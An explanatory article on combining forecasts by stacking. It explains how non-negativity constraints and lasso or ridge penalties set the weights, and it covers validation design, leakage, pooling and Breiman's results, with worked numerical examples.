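# Stacking forecasts with non-negative lasso and ridge regression: how the constraints and the penalty set the weights

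## Combining forecasts by regression

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. For example, a grid operator with three models of tomorrow's electricity demand can give each model's forecast a weight and add up the weighted forecasts. In machine learning, finding such weights from data is called stacking. The first models are called base models, and their outputs are base forecasts. A second model, the meta-learner, takes the base forecasts as inputs and produces the final forecast. When the meta-learner is a linear regression, its coefficients are the weights. One common version of that regression forbids negative weights, usually leaves out the intercept, and adds a lasso or ridge penalty on large weights.

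Combining forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts have errors with correlation ρ, their average has an expected squared error (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one (Clements 2017, *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*). The squared error therefore halves if the errors are independent, but falls by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9. Clements also gives an early example with yearly forecasts of an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. The squared errors summed to 263.3 for a linear trend and 84.4 for an exponential trend, but to 78.8 for a mix with weights of 0.16 on the linear trend and 0.84 on the exponential. The much worse model helped because it forecast too low in years when the better one forecast too high. The gain is small, though, and it was measured on the same errors used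 to set the weights. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their average past error, without combining, did slightly better, at 77.0.

*Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of this literature by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), gives two more reasons to combine. Different models often draw on different information, and a sudden change in the process may make one model's forecasts much worse but not another's. The easiest combination is the simple average, which gives every base forecast the same weight, with the weights summing to one. Setting these weights takes no past data. In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox-weighing competition was remarkably close to the ox's true weight. More recently, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries in the M4 forecasting competition were combinations of models, as Felici and Sudoso (2023) note in *Optimizing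 accuracy and diversity*. The simple average is hard to beat, largely because estimated weights bring estimation errors. But it gives a poor forecast as much weight as a good one, which can make the combination less accurate.

### An example with three forecasts

Take a quantity that stays around 100, so that its mean square is 10,000, and three base models, A, B and C. Each base forecast equals the outcome plus an error. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the outcome. Their variances and covariances, which together make up the error covariance matrix, are these:

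| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.8 | 2 |
| B | 4.8 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 |

A is typically off by 2, and B and C by 3. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as one would expect of two similar models built on the same data. The errors of A and C have a correlation of only 0.33.

Write wᵢ for the weight on forecast i, s for the total weight, and σᵢⱼ for the entries of the table. The mean squared error of the combined forecast is then

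10,000 (1 − s)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢⱼ

The first part is the error from a combination that is too high or too low overall, and it is zero when the weights sum to one. A alone has an error variance of 4.00. The simple average has (4 + 9 + 9 + 2 × (4.8 + 2 + 2))/9 = 4.40, so averaging is worse here than using A alone. Weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on C give a lower variance than A alone, 2.56 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 3.56, even though C alone has more than twice the squared error of A.

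Anyone who knew the table could calculate good weights directly, but in practice forecasters must estimate them from past forecasts and outcomes alone.

### Two lines of work

In 1963 G. A. Barnard compared two methods of forecasting airline traffic, the then-new Box–Jenkins models and the older exponential smoothing. Box–Jenkins did better, but a simple average of the two beat both, as Granger (2001) recalls in *Combining Forecasts*. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, then tried unequal weights. They derived the weights from each forecast's past errors, choosing weights that summed to one and minimised the variance of the combined error. They showed, again on airline passenger data, that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan estimated the weights by ordinary least squares, regressing past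 outcomes on past forecasts. Their three versions differ in whether they include an intercept and whether the weights must sum to one. As Wang and colleagues explain, the version without an intercept and with weights summing to one gives exactly the weights of the 1969 method. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, trace the regression idea back to Crane and Crotty in 1967.

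Stacking grew out of the problem of choosing among learning algorithms. The usual method was cross-validation, which hides part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, scores its predictions on the hidden part, and keeps the best algorithm. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed keeping all the predictions and using them as inputs to a second learning problem, whose target is the true answer. For a new case, the original algorithms are retrained on all the data, and the second learner combines their predictions into a final one. Picking the best algorithm and taking a simple average are both special cases with a very crude second learner. Wolpert gave no rule for choosing a better one and called such choices "black art". In 1996, Leo Breiman settled on a weighted sum of the predictions, with weights fitted on cross-validated data. According to Chen, Klusowski and Tan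 (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, Breiman first tried a ridge constraint on the weights because the predictions were highly correlated, then switched to requiring non-negative weights, which seemed to perform best.

The two lines of research have now more or less merged. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) includes weighted averages of forecasts among stacking methods. The weights minimise a loss on past outcomes and are often required to be non-negative and sum to one.

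### Why ordinary least squares gives unstable weights

The explanatory variables in a typical regression measure different things, such as income and temperature, but in forecast combination they are all guesses at the same number, so they can be very highly correlated. In the example, the squares of forecasts A and B average 10,004 and 10,009, and their product averages 10,004.8. The correlation between the two forecasts is therefore 0.9998 when the means are not subtracted, as in a regression with no intercept.

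When the forecasts are similar, past data determine the total weight quite precisely but leave the split between models very uncertain. If A and B both forecast 103, any split of the weight between them gives the same combined forecast, so the outcome gives no information about which split is right. Only periods in which the forecasts disagree help, and the forecasts disagree less when the models' errors are more alike.

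The case of two equally accurate forecasts makes this exact. Let each have error variance σ², let the errors have correlation ρ, and let the weights sum to one. As Clements shows, fitting the weight then amounts to regressing the error of one forecast on the difference between the two errors. That difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the error that remains after the best combination has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The standard error of a regression slope is the square root of the remaining variance divided by the variance of the input times T, the number of past periods. So the standard error of the weight is about

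½ √[ (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ) T) ]

The standard error depends only on the correlation and the length of the record, not on the accuracy of the forecasts. With 20 past periods and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.19, which is tolerable for a weight whose true value is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.95, it is 0.70, and the estimated weight falls outside the range from zero to one in a little under half of samples. Whenever one of the two weights exceeds one, the other is negative.

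Correlations of that size are normal in economics. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) computed 48 correlations between the errors of four well-known econometric models in forecasting US gross national product. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. In one case, which they chose as an extreme example, they estimated the weights from only five past quarters. The four forecasts of growth lay between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. The weights were −2.364, 0.116, 3.355 and −0.107, which sum to one. The combined forecast was −9.0%, because the lowest forecast got the largest weight and the highest forecast got the most negative one.

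A longer record helps, but with windows of 20 quarters, least squares without an intercept still had a higher mean squared error than the simple average in seven of Clemen and Winkler's eight comparisons. These covered real and nominal output at four horizons. Twenty periods would be a short history for daily or hourly data. But reaching the same precision takes thirteen times as many periods with a correlation of 0.95 as with one of 0.5, and the models themselves change over long histories.

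Weiss and colleagues use the name "bouncing betas" for the problem that a small change in the sample can shift the whole set of coefficients. Merz and Pazzani, in *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, also met the same redundancy when they combined neural networks, and *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price* (2025) gives this redundancy as a reason to constrain the weights on four models of electricity prices. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, warn that unconstrained weights can become arbitrarily large and that highly correlated forecasts make negative weights likely.

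The forecasts A, B and C are a mild case. With 20 past periods, the standard errors of their least-squares weights are about 0.28, 0.23 and 0.14, while the standard error of the weights' total is about 0.004. So even here an analyst could easily get the sign of B's weight wrong, or give A half or one and a half times its correct weight.

### The penalties and the full objective

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize past squared error, however large those weights are. A penalty adds a term that grows with the size of the weights, so a large weight must improve the fit enough to offset the increase in the penalty. The lasso penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the ridge penalty to the sum of the squared weights. For the four weights in the extreme case above, the absolute values add up to 5.94 and the squares to 16.87, compared with 1 and 0.25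 for four equal weights of 0.25. Either penalty would be much larger for the estimated weights than for equal weights, especially the ridge penalty, because squaring gives the largest weights more influence on the sum.

The lasso and ridge penalties also differ for moderate weights. The lasso penalty is the same for a weight of one on a single forecast as for weights of 0.5 on each of two forecasts, whereas the ridge penalty is twice as large for the single weight. Ridge therefore favours spreading the weight across forecasts, while the lasso does not and can set some weights to exactly zero.

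Let yₜ be the outcome in period t, and fₜᵢ the forecast that base model i made for that period. The T periods form the validation window, a stretch of the past whose outcomes were hidden from the base models. Stacking then chooses the weights that

minimise  (1/2T) Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ)² + λ₁ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + (λ₂/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²

subject to  wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The first term is half the mean squared error. For the three forecasts of the example, with a long enough window, it is 2.00 for A alone and 2.20 for the simple average. The condition wᵢ ≥ 0 is the non-negativity constraint. The formula also has no intercept, a second constraint that makes the combined forecast a weighted sum of the base forecasts.

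λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalty strengths. Setting λ₂ to zero gives the non-negative lasso, and setting λ₁ to zero gives non-negative ridge. Setting both to zero gives non-negative least squares, and removing the non-negativity constraint as well gives ordinary least squares. Most applications use only one penalty, so λ without a subscript is usually enough. Much software calls it alpha.

Published versions differ in small ways that matter when copying a setting from one to another. For example, *Remote Sensing-Based Hybrid Statistical and Machine Learning Ensemble Modeling of Yellowfin Tuna* (2026) predicts tuna catches in the Indian Ocean by combining five base models with non-negative ridge. Its objective includes an intercept and uses the sum of the squared errors, whereas the formula above uses half their mean. Ignoring the intercept, a penalty strength of 10 in that paper is equivalent to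 λ₂ = 0.1 here for a window of 100 observations.

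## Building the past forecasts that the weights are fitted on

Where no archive of real forecasts exists, the usual way to get past forecasts for the regression is to hide the end of the history from the base models and let them forecast it. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020), in *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting*, did this for weekly data, including the 359 weekly series of the M4 competition, which needed forecasts for the next 13 weeks. They combined four base models: a neural network trained on all the series together and three statistical models fitted to each series separately. The procedure has seven steps:

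1. Hold back the last 13 weeks of every series as the validation window.
2. Fit the base models on the earlier weeks.
3. Forecast the 13 held-back weeks with each model.
4. Put the four forecasts for each series and week in one row, next to the actual value.
5. Regress the actual values on the forecasts to get the weights. Godahewa and colleagues use a lasso with non-negative weights.
6. Fit the base models again, this time on the whole of each series, and forecast the next 13 weeks.
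7. Combine these new forecasts using the weights from step 5.

Li and Ruan (2026), in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, followed the same order with monthly numbers of Chinese tourists visiting 20 destinations. They trained their models on data from before 2018, fitted the weights on the 24 months of 2018 and 2019, and then retrained the models on all data up to the end of 2019.

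Refitting lets the base models learn from the most recent data, but the weights still come from models trained on a shorter history. One of Godahewa and colleagues' datasets, on cash withdrawals, has series of 105 weeks. Holding back eight weeks leaves 97, less than two full yearly cycles, so a seasonal model may forecast worse in the validation window than it would after refitting. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* skips the refit in its experiments and uses the models trained for the last validation window. This saves a round of training, but those models are never trained on the newest data.

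### Why the outcomes must be hidden

A base model's fit to its own training data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, because a more flexible model fits that data better whether or not it has captured a real pattern. For example, a regression with 12 irrelevant explanatory variables, fitted to 24 observations of pure noise with a variance of 9, has an average squared error of 4.5 on its training data and 13.5 on new outcomes.

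Stacking on in-sample fits gives more weight to more flexible models. Chen and colleagues consider nested regressions, in which each larger model contains all the variables of the smaller ones. Least squares then gives the largest model a weight of one and the others zero, because any weighted sum of the fits is a linear combination of the largest model's variables, and the largest model already has the smallest squared error on the training data of any such combination. In the example with forecasts A, B and C, if C reproduced its training data exactly, the in-sample weights would be one on C and zero on A and B, even though C's real forecasts have an error variance of 9 and A's only 4.

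The weights can overfit too, so a fair test of the combined forecast needs outcomes that were not used to fit the base models or the weights. Li and Ruan report errors for their stacked forecasts on the same 24 months that they used to fit the weights and to drop four of their 17 models. With 13 free weights and 24 independent observations, least squares would make the squared error look less than half its true size. Constraints and penalties reduce this effect but do not remove it.

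### How the future leaks in

*4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting app, defines leakage as training on information that nobody could have had when making the forecast. Ordinary cross-validation can leak because it assigns periods to folds at random. A held-out period then usually has training periods on both sides, so the model fills a gap instead of forecasting. For a random walk, a series that moves by an independent random step with variance 1 each period, the best forecast one period ahead has an error variance of 1, but the average of the values just before and just after a held-out one has an error variance of only ½. Random folds would therefore give a large weight to a base model that is good at filling gaps, even if it forecasts badly.

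*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measures the effect of a related mistake on recurrent neural networks trained on short, overlapping stretches of a series. If the analyst cuts the series into stretches before splitting off the test data, some test values also appear in training stretches. In the worst case, with ten-fold cross-validation, this leak lowered the measured root mean squared error from 2.09 to 1.68.

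Random folds can work in some cases. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), they were adequate for typical benchmark datasets with no time structure. They also agreed with tests on later data for exchange rates, where past values are of little help in predicting future ones. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), random folds are also valid for models that use only the past values of the series and do not underfit, because the errors in one period then contain no information about the errors in another. But stacks usually mix several kinds of model, so this exception rarely covers all of them.

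Leakage can also happen before anyone fits a model. Filling in missing values, clipping outliers and selecting variables all use the data, so *4Cast Lab* now repeats these steps inside each fold. The effect was small in its tests, where filling gaps and clipping outliers moved the scores by 0.03 or less. Li and Ruan fill gaps with a Kalman smoother, which uses values on both sides of a gap. A smoother has to run on the training data alone, or values from after the training period will affect the filled ones.

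For pretrained forecasting models, holding back the validation window may not be enough. These models are trained on large public collections of time series, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the training data may include benchmark data. This overlap is hard to detect, because a low error may only mean that the series is smooth or that the model generalises well. A pretrained model that has seen the validation window would get too much weight. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles* includes one pretrained model, Chronos, among its 11 base models.

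### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single validation window may be unusual. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or shift in level can make a poor model beat a better one. Hewamalage and colleagues define the forecast origin as the last date of data available to the model. The seven steps above use a fixed origin, whereas rolling-origin evaluation repeats the hold-out at successive dates.

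With five windows of 13 weeks, for example, the forecaster first hides the last 65 weeks, trains the base models on the rest and forecasts the first 13 hidden weeks. In the next round, the forecaster hides the last 52 weeks and forecasts the first 13 of those, and so on until only the last 13 are hidden. The rows from all five rounds then go into one regression. For the M4 weekly series, this would give 23,335 rows instead of 4,667 if every series were long enough. The training history can grow with each round or keep a fixed length, and the function described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* offers both options.

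The outcomes held out in one round become training data in the next, which is valid as long as each model forecasts only periods after its own training data. The weights must also be fitted only on outcomes known when the forecast is made, so for a forecast h periods ahead, the latest usable outcome is h periods before the target. Dudek (2025), in *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning*, combined forecasts of hourly electricity demand in 35 European countries, refitting the combination for each of 100 test hours per country using only earlier hours.

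Each extra window requires training every base model again, and older windows may resemble the future less. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles* compares one to five windows. Selecting the single best model gave its best results with one window, which suggests that the older windows were less informative. Nonlinear meta-learners gained the most from extra windows.

### One regression or many

A forecaster with many series can fit one regression for each series, one for each forecast horizon (one week ahead, two weeks ahead and so on), or a single regression for all series and horizons. The choice determines how many observations there are for each weight. The table gives the counts for one validation window, using the 13 models and 20 destinations from Li and Ruan and the four models and 359 series from Godahewa and colleagues.

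| | 13 models, 20 series of 24 months | 4 models, 359 series of 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One regression per series | 24 rows, 1.8 per weight | 13 rows, 3.3 per weight |
| One regression per horizon | 20 rows, 1.5 per weight | 359 rows, 90 per weight |
| One pooled regression | 480 rows, 37 per weight | 4,667 rows, 1,167 per weight |

Li and Ruan do not specify which of these they used. Without pooling, they would have hardly enough data to estimate 13 weights, so the weights would depend largely on the constraints and the penalty.

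The formula for two equally accurate forecasts with an error correlation of 0.95 gives a standard error for the weight of 0.87 with 13 rows, 0.16 with 359 and 0.05 with 4,667. The last figure is too low because the 13 rows from one series are not independent. A model that misses a shift in level will probably be wrong in the same direction for all 13 weeks. In the extreme case, where the errors are perfectly correlated within each series and the gaps between the forecasts stay the same, the 4,667 rows give no more precision than 359 independent rows.

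Dudek's linear regression was less accurate when it was fitted on fewer rows. It had 16 base forecasts and an intercept, and Dudek fitted it either on all the earlier hours of the year, more than 4,000, or on only the 20 to 300 hours with the most similar base forecasts. It was most accurate with all the rows, and of the four non-recurrent meta-learners, it was the most sensitive to the number of rows.

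Pooling also has a drawback, because it gives all series and horizons the same weights. A model without a seasonal component may be best for short series and worst for long ones, and a model that does well one week ahead may do badly at 13 weeks. Godahewa and colleagues compared a pooled regression with separate regressions for each horizon, and the pooled one had the lower mean error on five of their six datasets.

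Weights can also be partly shared. Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, start with separate weights for every series, horizon step and quantile, then add penalties that make the weights more alike along each of these dimensions. A very strong penalty across series gives every series the same weights, while a penalty of zero lets them differ freely. With a single window and no penalty, each set of weights is fitted to only one outcome.

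### Series of very different size

Pooling raw numbers lets the largest series dominate, because least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors. Li and Ruan's final forecasts had a root mean squared error of 878 visitors a month for Chile and 1,328,443 for Hong Kong. If a pooled regression had errors like those of the 20 final forecasts, Hong Kong would account for 93% of the total squared error, and Hong Kong and Macao together for 99%, so the other 18 destinations would get weights that suit those two.

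For example, suppose a forecaster combines only A and C, with weights that sum to one, for two series. The first is the series around 100 from the running example, for which the best weight on A is 0.78. The second is ten times as large, with errors ten times as large, but C is more accurate for it and the best weight on A is 0.22. A pooled regression on the raw numbers gives A a weight of 0.23, which is close to the best weight for the large series. For the small series, this weight raises the error variance of the combination from 3.56 at the best weight to 6.28, which is worse than using A alone.

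One remedy is to divide each series' forecasts and outcomes by the same measure of the series' size. If the regression has no intercept, this changes how much each series counts but not what the weights mean, so they still apply directly to the original forecasts. In the small case, the two series then count equally and A gets a weight of 0.5. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles* divides each error by the series' average absolute change from one season to the next. The forecaster must calculate the measure from data before the validation window, or it too will leak information from that window.

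Dividing by the series mean is common, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this does not solve the problem for series with strong trends. A series that rises steadily from 100 to 1,000 has a mean of 550, while its latest values are near 1,000. With equal percentage errors, the rising series still counts about three times as much in the window as a flat series.

### Fitting the weights on logarithms

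Godahewa and colleagues take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before the regression. A difference between two logarithms is approximately a percentage difference, so a 5% error counts about the same in a small series as in a large one. With no intercept, the combined forecast in logarithms is

log ŷ = w₁ log f₁ + w₂ log f₂ + … + wₙ log fₙ

Taking exponentials of both sides gives

ŷ = f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × … × fₙ^wₙ

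When the weights sum to one, this is a weighted geometric mean of the base forecasts, which is never above the weighted arithmetic mean. The gap is tiny when the forecasts are close. For example, forecasts of 100 and 110 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 101.9 and an arithmetic mean of 102. But forecasts of 100 and 400 with equal weights have a geometric mean of 200 and an arithmetic mean of 250.

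The total weight also has a different effect in a regression on logarithms. In a regression on the original numbers, a total of 0.98 lowers every forecast by 2%. On logarithms, it raises the geometric mean to the power 0.98, which lowers 100 to 91 (a 9% reduction) and 1,000,000 to about 759,000 (24%). These percentages would change if the analyst counted in thousands.

Zero has no logarithm, so where zeros occur, Godahewa and colleagues add 1 to the values before taking logs. This makes little difference to large values, but it leaves series with values well below 1 almost untransformed, because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small.

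The exponential of a good forecast of the logarithm is on average too low. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly a 20% error, the average outcome is about 2% higher than this forecast. Forecasters who need an average, for example to add up demand over many products, have to correct for this.

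## Why the weights are not allowed to be negative

A negative weight means that the combined forecast falls when one of the base forecasts rises. Such a weight is sometimes the best one, even though all the base forecasts predict the same number. In those cases, the non-negativity constraint would make the combination slightly worse if the forecaster knew the error covariance matrix exactly. Forecasters use the constraint anyway because they have to estimate the weights, and weights estimated from a short history are often negative by chance.

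### When the best weight is negative

Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. Let w be the weight on the second forecast and 1 − w the weight on the first. (In the running example, a regression without an intercept gives weights that sum to one within 0.001, so fixing the sum changes almost nothing.) The error variance of the combination is

(1 − w)² σ₁² + w² σ₂² + 2w(1 − w) σ₁₂

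Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₁² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The weight is therefore negative when the covariance of the errors is larger than the first forecast's error variance. Since σ₁₂ = ρσ₁σ₂, this condition is the same as ρ > σ₁/σ₂. Only the less accurate forecast can get a negative weight, because a covariance is never larger than the larger of the two variances.

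Bates and Granger derived this formula, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, use it to study when negative weights arise. In the running example, A's error variance is 4 and its covariance with B is 4.8, so combining only A and B gives B a weight of (4 − 4.8)/(4 + 9 − 9.6) = −0.24 and A a weight of 1.24. The combination's error variance is 3.81, compared with 4.00 for A alone. The covariance of A and C is only 2, so C gets a positive weight, 0.22, when only those two are combined.

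The negative weight on B works because B tends to make the same errors as A, only larger. When A is too high by 1, B is on average too high by 4.8/4 = 1.2. So if B is above A, A is probably too high, and the best forecast is below both. If A is 102 and B is 105, the combination is 102 − 0.235 × 3 = 101.3. Low accuracy alone does not justify a negative weight, because if B were A plus independent noise, the covariance would equal A's variance and the best weight on B would be zero.

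For any number of forecasts, the best weights that sum to one are Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), where Σ is the error covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Wang and colleagues credit this extension to Newbold and Granger in 1974. Radchenko and colleagues also give the condition for a forecast to get a negative weight, which is that the slopes from regressing its error on the errors of all the others sum to more than one. For B, the slopes are 1.225 on A and −0.05 on C, which sum to 1.175.

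The formula becomes very sensitive when two forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose the errors of the first forecast have a standard deviation of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.97 with the errors of the second. The second forecast's best weight is 1.32 if its errors have a standard deviation of 1.9, 0.50 if it is 2.0, and −0.28 if it is 2.1. Twenty past errors are not enough to tell these cases apart reliably.

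### What the constraint costs and what it saves

With all three forecasts and a known covariance matrix, the best weights that sum to one are 0.98 on A, −0.19 on B and 0.21 on C, and the error variance is 3.44. If the weights must also be non-negative, the best are 0.78, 0 and 0.22, which raises the error variance by about 3%, to 3.56.

Estimating the weights adds to the error. In the framework of *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues), the extra variance for two forecasts is the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, provided that the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts. For A and B with 20 past periods, this is 0.056 × 3.4 = 0.19. The best negative weight on B lowers the error variance by the same amount, from 4.00 to 3.81, so estimating the weight cancels the gain.

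With three forecasts, the sum-to-one rule leaves two weights to estimate. If the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next, the expected error variance with T past periods is 3.44 × (T − 1)/(T − 3). This is 4.42 with 10 periods, which is worse than using A alone, 3.84 with 20 periods, and 3.51 with 100.

The constraint helps if the true weight is positive or only slightly negative. For one weight with a normally distributed estimate, setting negative estimates to zero lowers the expected squared error unless the true weight is more than 0.84 standard errors below zero. B's true weight is −0.19, and its standard error with 20 periods is about 0.23. That puts it 0.82 standard errors below zero, so the constraint on B barely changes the expected error. With 10 periods the constraint lowers the error, and with 100 periods it raises it. But wrongly excluding B can never raise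 the error by much more than 0.12, the difference between 3.56 and 3.44, whereas unconstrained weights can produce very large errors when the history is short.

The constraint does no harm when the best weights are positive. For two equally accurate forecasts, the best weight on each is always 0.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95 and the weight is estimated from 20 periods, limiting the estimate to the range from zero to one cuts its mean squared error from 0.49 to about 0.16.

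Non-negative weights that sum to one also keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest base forecasts. These constraints would have prevented the combined growth forecast of −9.0% in Clemen and Winkler's extreme case. According to Chen and colleagues, Breiman thought that staying within this range was why non-negative weights work well. If the weights are non-negative but need not sum to one, the combined forecast can fall outside the range, but only slightly when the sum is close to one.

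### How non-negative least squares finds the weights

Write rₜ for the outcome in period t minus the combined forecast, and cᵢ for the average over the validation window of fₜᵢ × rₜ. If wᵢ rises by a very small amount δ, half the mean squared error falls by δ × cᵢ. So if cᵢ is positive, more weight on forecast i would improve the fit, and if it is negative, less weight would. Weights are therefore the best non-negative ones if they satisfy two conditions:

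- cᵢ = 0 for every forecast with a positive weight.
- cᵢ ≤ 0 for every forecast with a weight of zero.

These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary because the squared error is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. In the example, c is zero for A and C and −0.62 for B. B's weight is zero, and the fit would improve only if that weight became negative, which the constraint forbids.

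This is why the weights are exactly zero rather than just small. In the example, B's weight is zero whenever the covariance of its errors with A's is at least 4, which means a correlation of at least 0.67. Changes in the data that keep the covariance above that limit do not affect B's weight, whereas ordinary least squares would change it each time.

There is no formula for the constrained weights, because nobody knows in advance which of them will be zero. If the set of positive weights were known, ordinary least squares on those forecasts alone would give the answer. Lawson and Hanson's algorithm, which Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, use for stacking, searches for this set:

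1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. Compute c for each forecast that has a weight of zero. Stop if none is positive.
3. Otherwise, add the forecast with the largest c to the set and fit ordinary least squares on the set.
4. If all the new weights are positive, accept them and go back to step 2.
5. If some are not, move from the old weights towards the new ones until the first weight reaches zero. Remove that forecast from the set, fit again, and repeat the check.

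In the example, all three forecasts have the same c at the start. Suppose that the algorithm picks B first because of chance in the sample. B then has a weight of about one, and c is 7.0 for C and 4.2 for A, so the algorithm adds C. The weights on B and C are 0.5 each. c is still positive for A, so the algorithm adds A, and the new fit gives the free weights of 0.98 for A, −0.19 for B and 0.21 for C. The algorithm moves the old weights towards these, and B's weight reaches zero 73% of the way, where A has 0.71 and C has 0.29. The algorithm removes B and fits again, which gives 0.78 on A and 0.22 on C. c for B is now −0.62, so the algorithm stops. Each round lowers the squared error, so the algorithm never returns to the same set and always finishes.

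The constraint can also keep the weights small without any penalty. When the weights satisfy the two conditions, the average product of the combined forecast and the remaining error is zero, so the mean square of the combined forecast cannot be larger than the mean square of the outcomes. Now let m be the smallest average product of any two base forecasts, counting each forecast's product with itself. Non-negative weights cannot cancel each other, so the mean square of the combined forecast is at least m × s², where s is the total weight. Therefore

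s ≤ √(mean square of the outcomes / m)

In the example, m is 10,002 and the mean square of the outcomes is 10,000, so the total weight is below one and every weight is between zero and one. This limit does not depend on the number of forecasts, even when there are more forecasts than past periods. The lasso penalty also, in effect, caps the sum of the absolute weights.

The argument requires m to be clearly above zero. This is true for forecasts of sales, visitors or electricity demand, which are well above zero. It may not be true for quantities that vary around zero, such as daily stock returns. The average product of two forecasts can then be close to zero or negative, and the limit on the total weight becomes very loose or disappears.

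### Breiman's experiments

Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, tested non-negative least squares on regression trees of different sizes, and on linear regressions in a simulation. In one experiment, Breiman grew a large tree and pruned it step by step to get 50 trees, each containing the next smaller one. Their weights summed to 0.96. In another, Breiman made 40 linear regressions by dropping one variable at a time from the full model, and their weights summed to between 0.7 and 0.9. As Chen and colleagues report, Breiman found that the combination "appears to almost always" have a lower error than the single model with the lowest cross-validation error, but had no general proof.

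The constraint suits nested models because what the largest models add is the most likely to be noise. Suppose three nested models, from smallest to largest, have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combination then contains the smallest model in full, half of what the second model adds to it, and a fifth of what the third model adds to the second. With non-negative weights, these fractions can only stay the same or fall as the models grow. With free weights, the combination could use the last additions in full and only half of the early ones.

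Chen and colleagues have since proved a version of Breiman's finding for nested linear models, where each model contains the previous one. Their combination has a strictly lower expected error than the single model chosen by a standard criterion such as AIC, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. The gain is larger when the data are noisier. The proof assumes that the noise is normal with known variance and that each model has at least three more parameters than the one before. Chen and colleagues also fit the weights using a penalty on model size instead of cross-validated predictions. The result therefore explains Breiman's trees and regressions better than it explains a combination of a neural network and exponential smoothing, neither of which contains the other.

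Breiman concluded that stacking needs non-negative weights to beat the best single model reliably in regression problems, as did LeBlanc and Tibshirani in 1993. Ting and Witten found no such need in classification, where the task is to choose a category. They combined the class probabilities from three learning algorithms (a decision tree, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours) on ten datasets, with a separate linear regression for each class. They tried regressions with an intercept and unconstrained weights, with unconstrained weights and no intercept, and with non-negative weights and no intercept. The error rates of the three versions differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on nine datasets. On the tenth, which had 368 cases, the error rate was 15.2% for the non-negative version and 15.8% for the other two.

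The difference is likely because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Errors in the weights often change the scores without changing their order, whereas any error in the weights of a combined forecast changes the forecast. Ting and Witten still recommend the constraint because it makes the weights easier to interpret. For one class in a dataset on faulty digital displays, the weights were −0.05, −0.25 and 0.72 without the constraint, and 0, 0 and 0.68 with it.

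### The constraint as a change to the covariance matrix

Choosing forecast weights that sum to one and minimise the error variance is mathematically the same as choosing the portfolio of shares with the lowest risk. The errors take the place of the returns, and a negative weight corresponds to a short sale, a bet that a share will fall. Jagannathan and Ma (2002) found in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* that forbidding short sales has the same effect as shrinking the larger entries of the covariance matrix and then choosing the weights with short sales allowed.

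Zou and colleagues apply this result to forecasts. The constraint on forecast i has a multiplier, which measures how much the forecaster would gain from a slightly negative weight. It is zero for every forecast with a positive weight. If the forecaster subtracts the multiplier of i from each of its covariances with the other forecasts, and twice the multiplier from its variance, the free weights for the new matrix are the constrained weights for the old one. (If two forecasts both have positive multipliers, the forecaster subtracts both from their covariance.)

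In the example, B's multiplier is 0.62, the size of the negative c for B in the optimality conditions. Here are the entries of the matrix that change:

| | Original | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of B | 9 | 7.76 |
| Covariance of A and B | 4.8 | 4.18 |
| Covariance of B and C | 2 | 1.38 |

The free weights for the adjusted matrix are exactly 0.78, 0 and 0.22.

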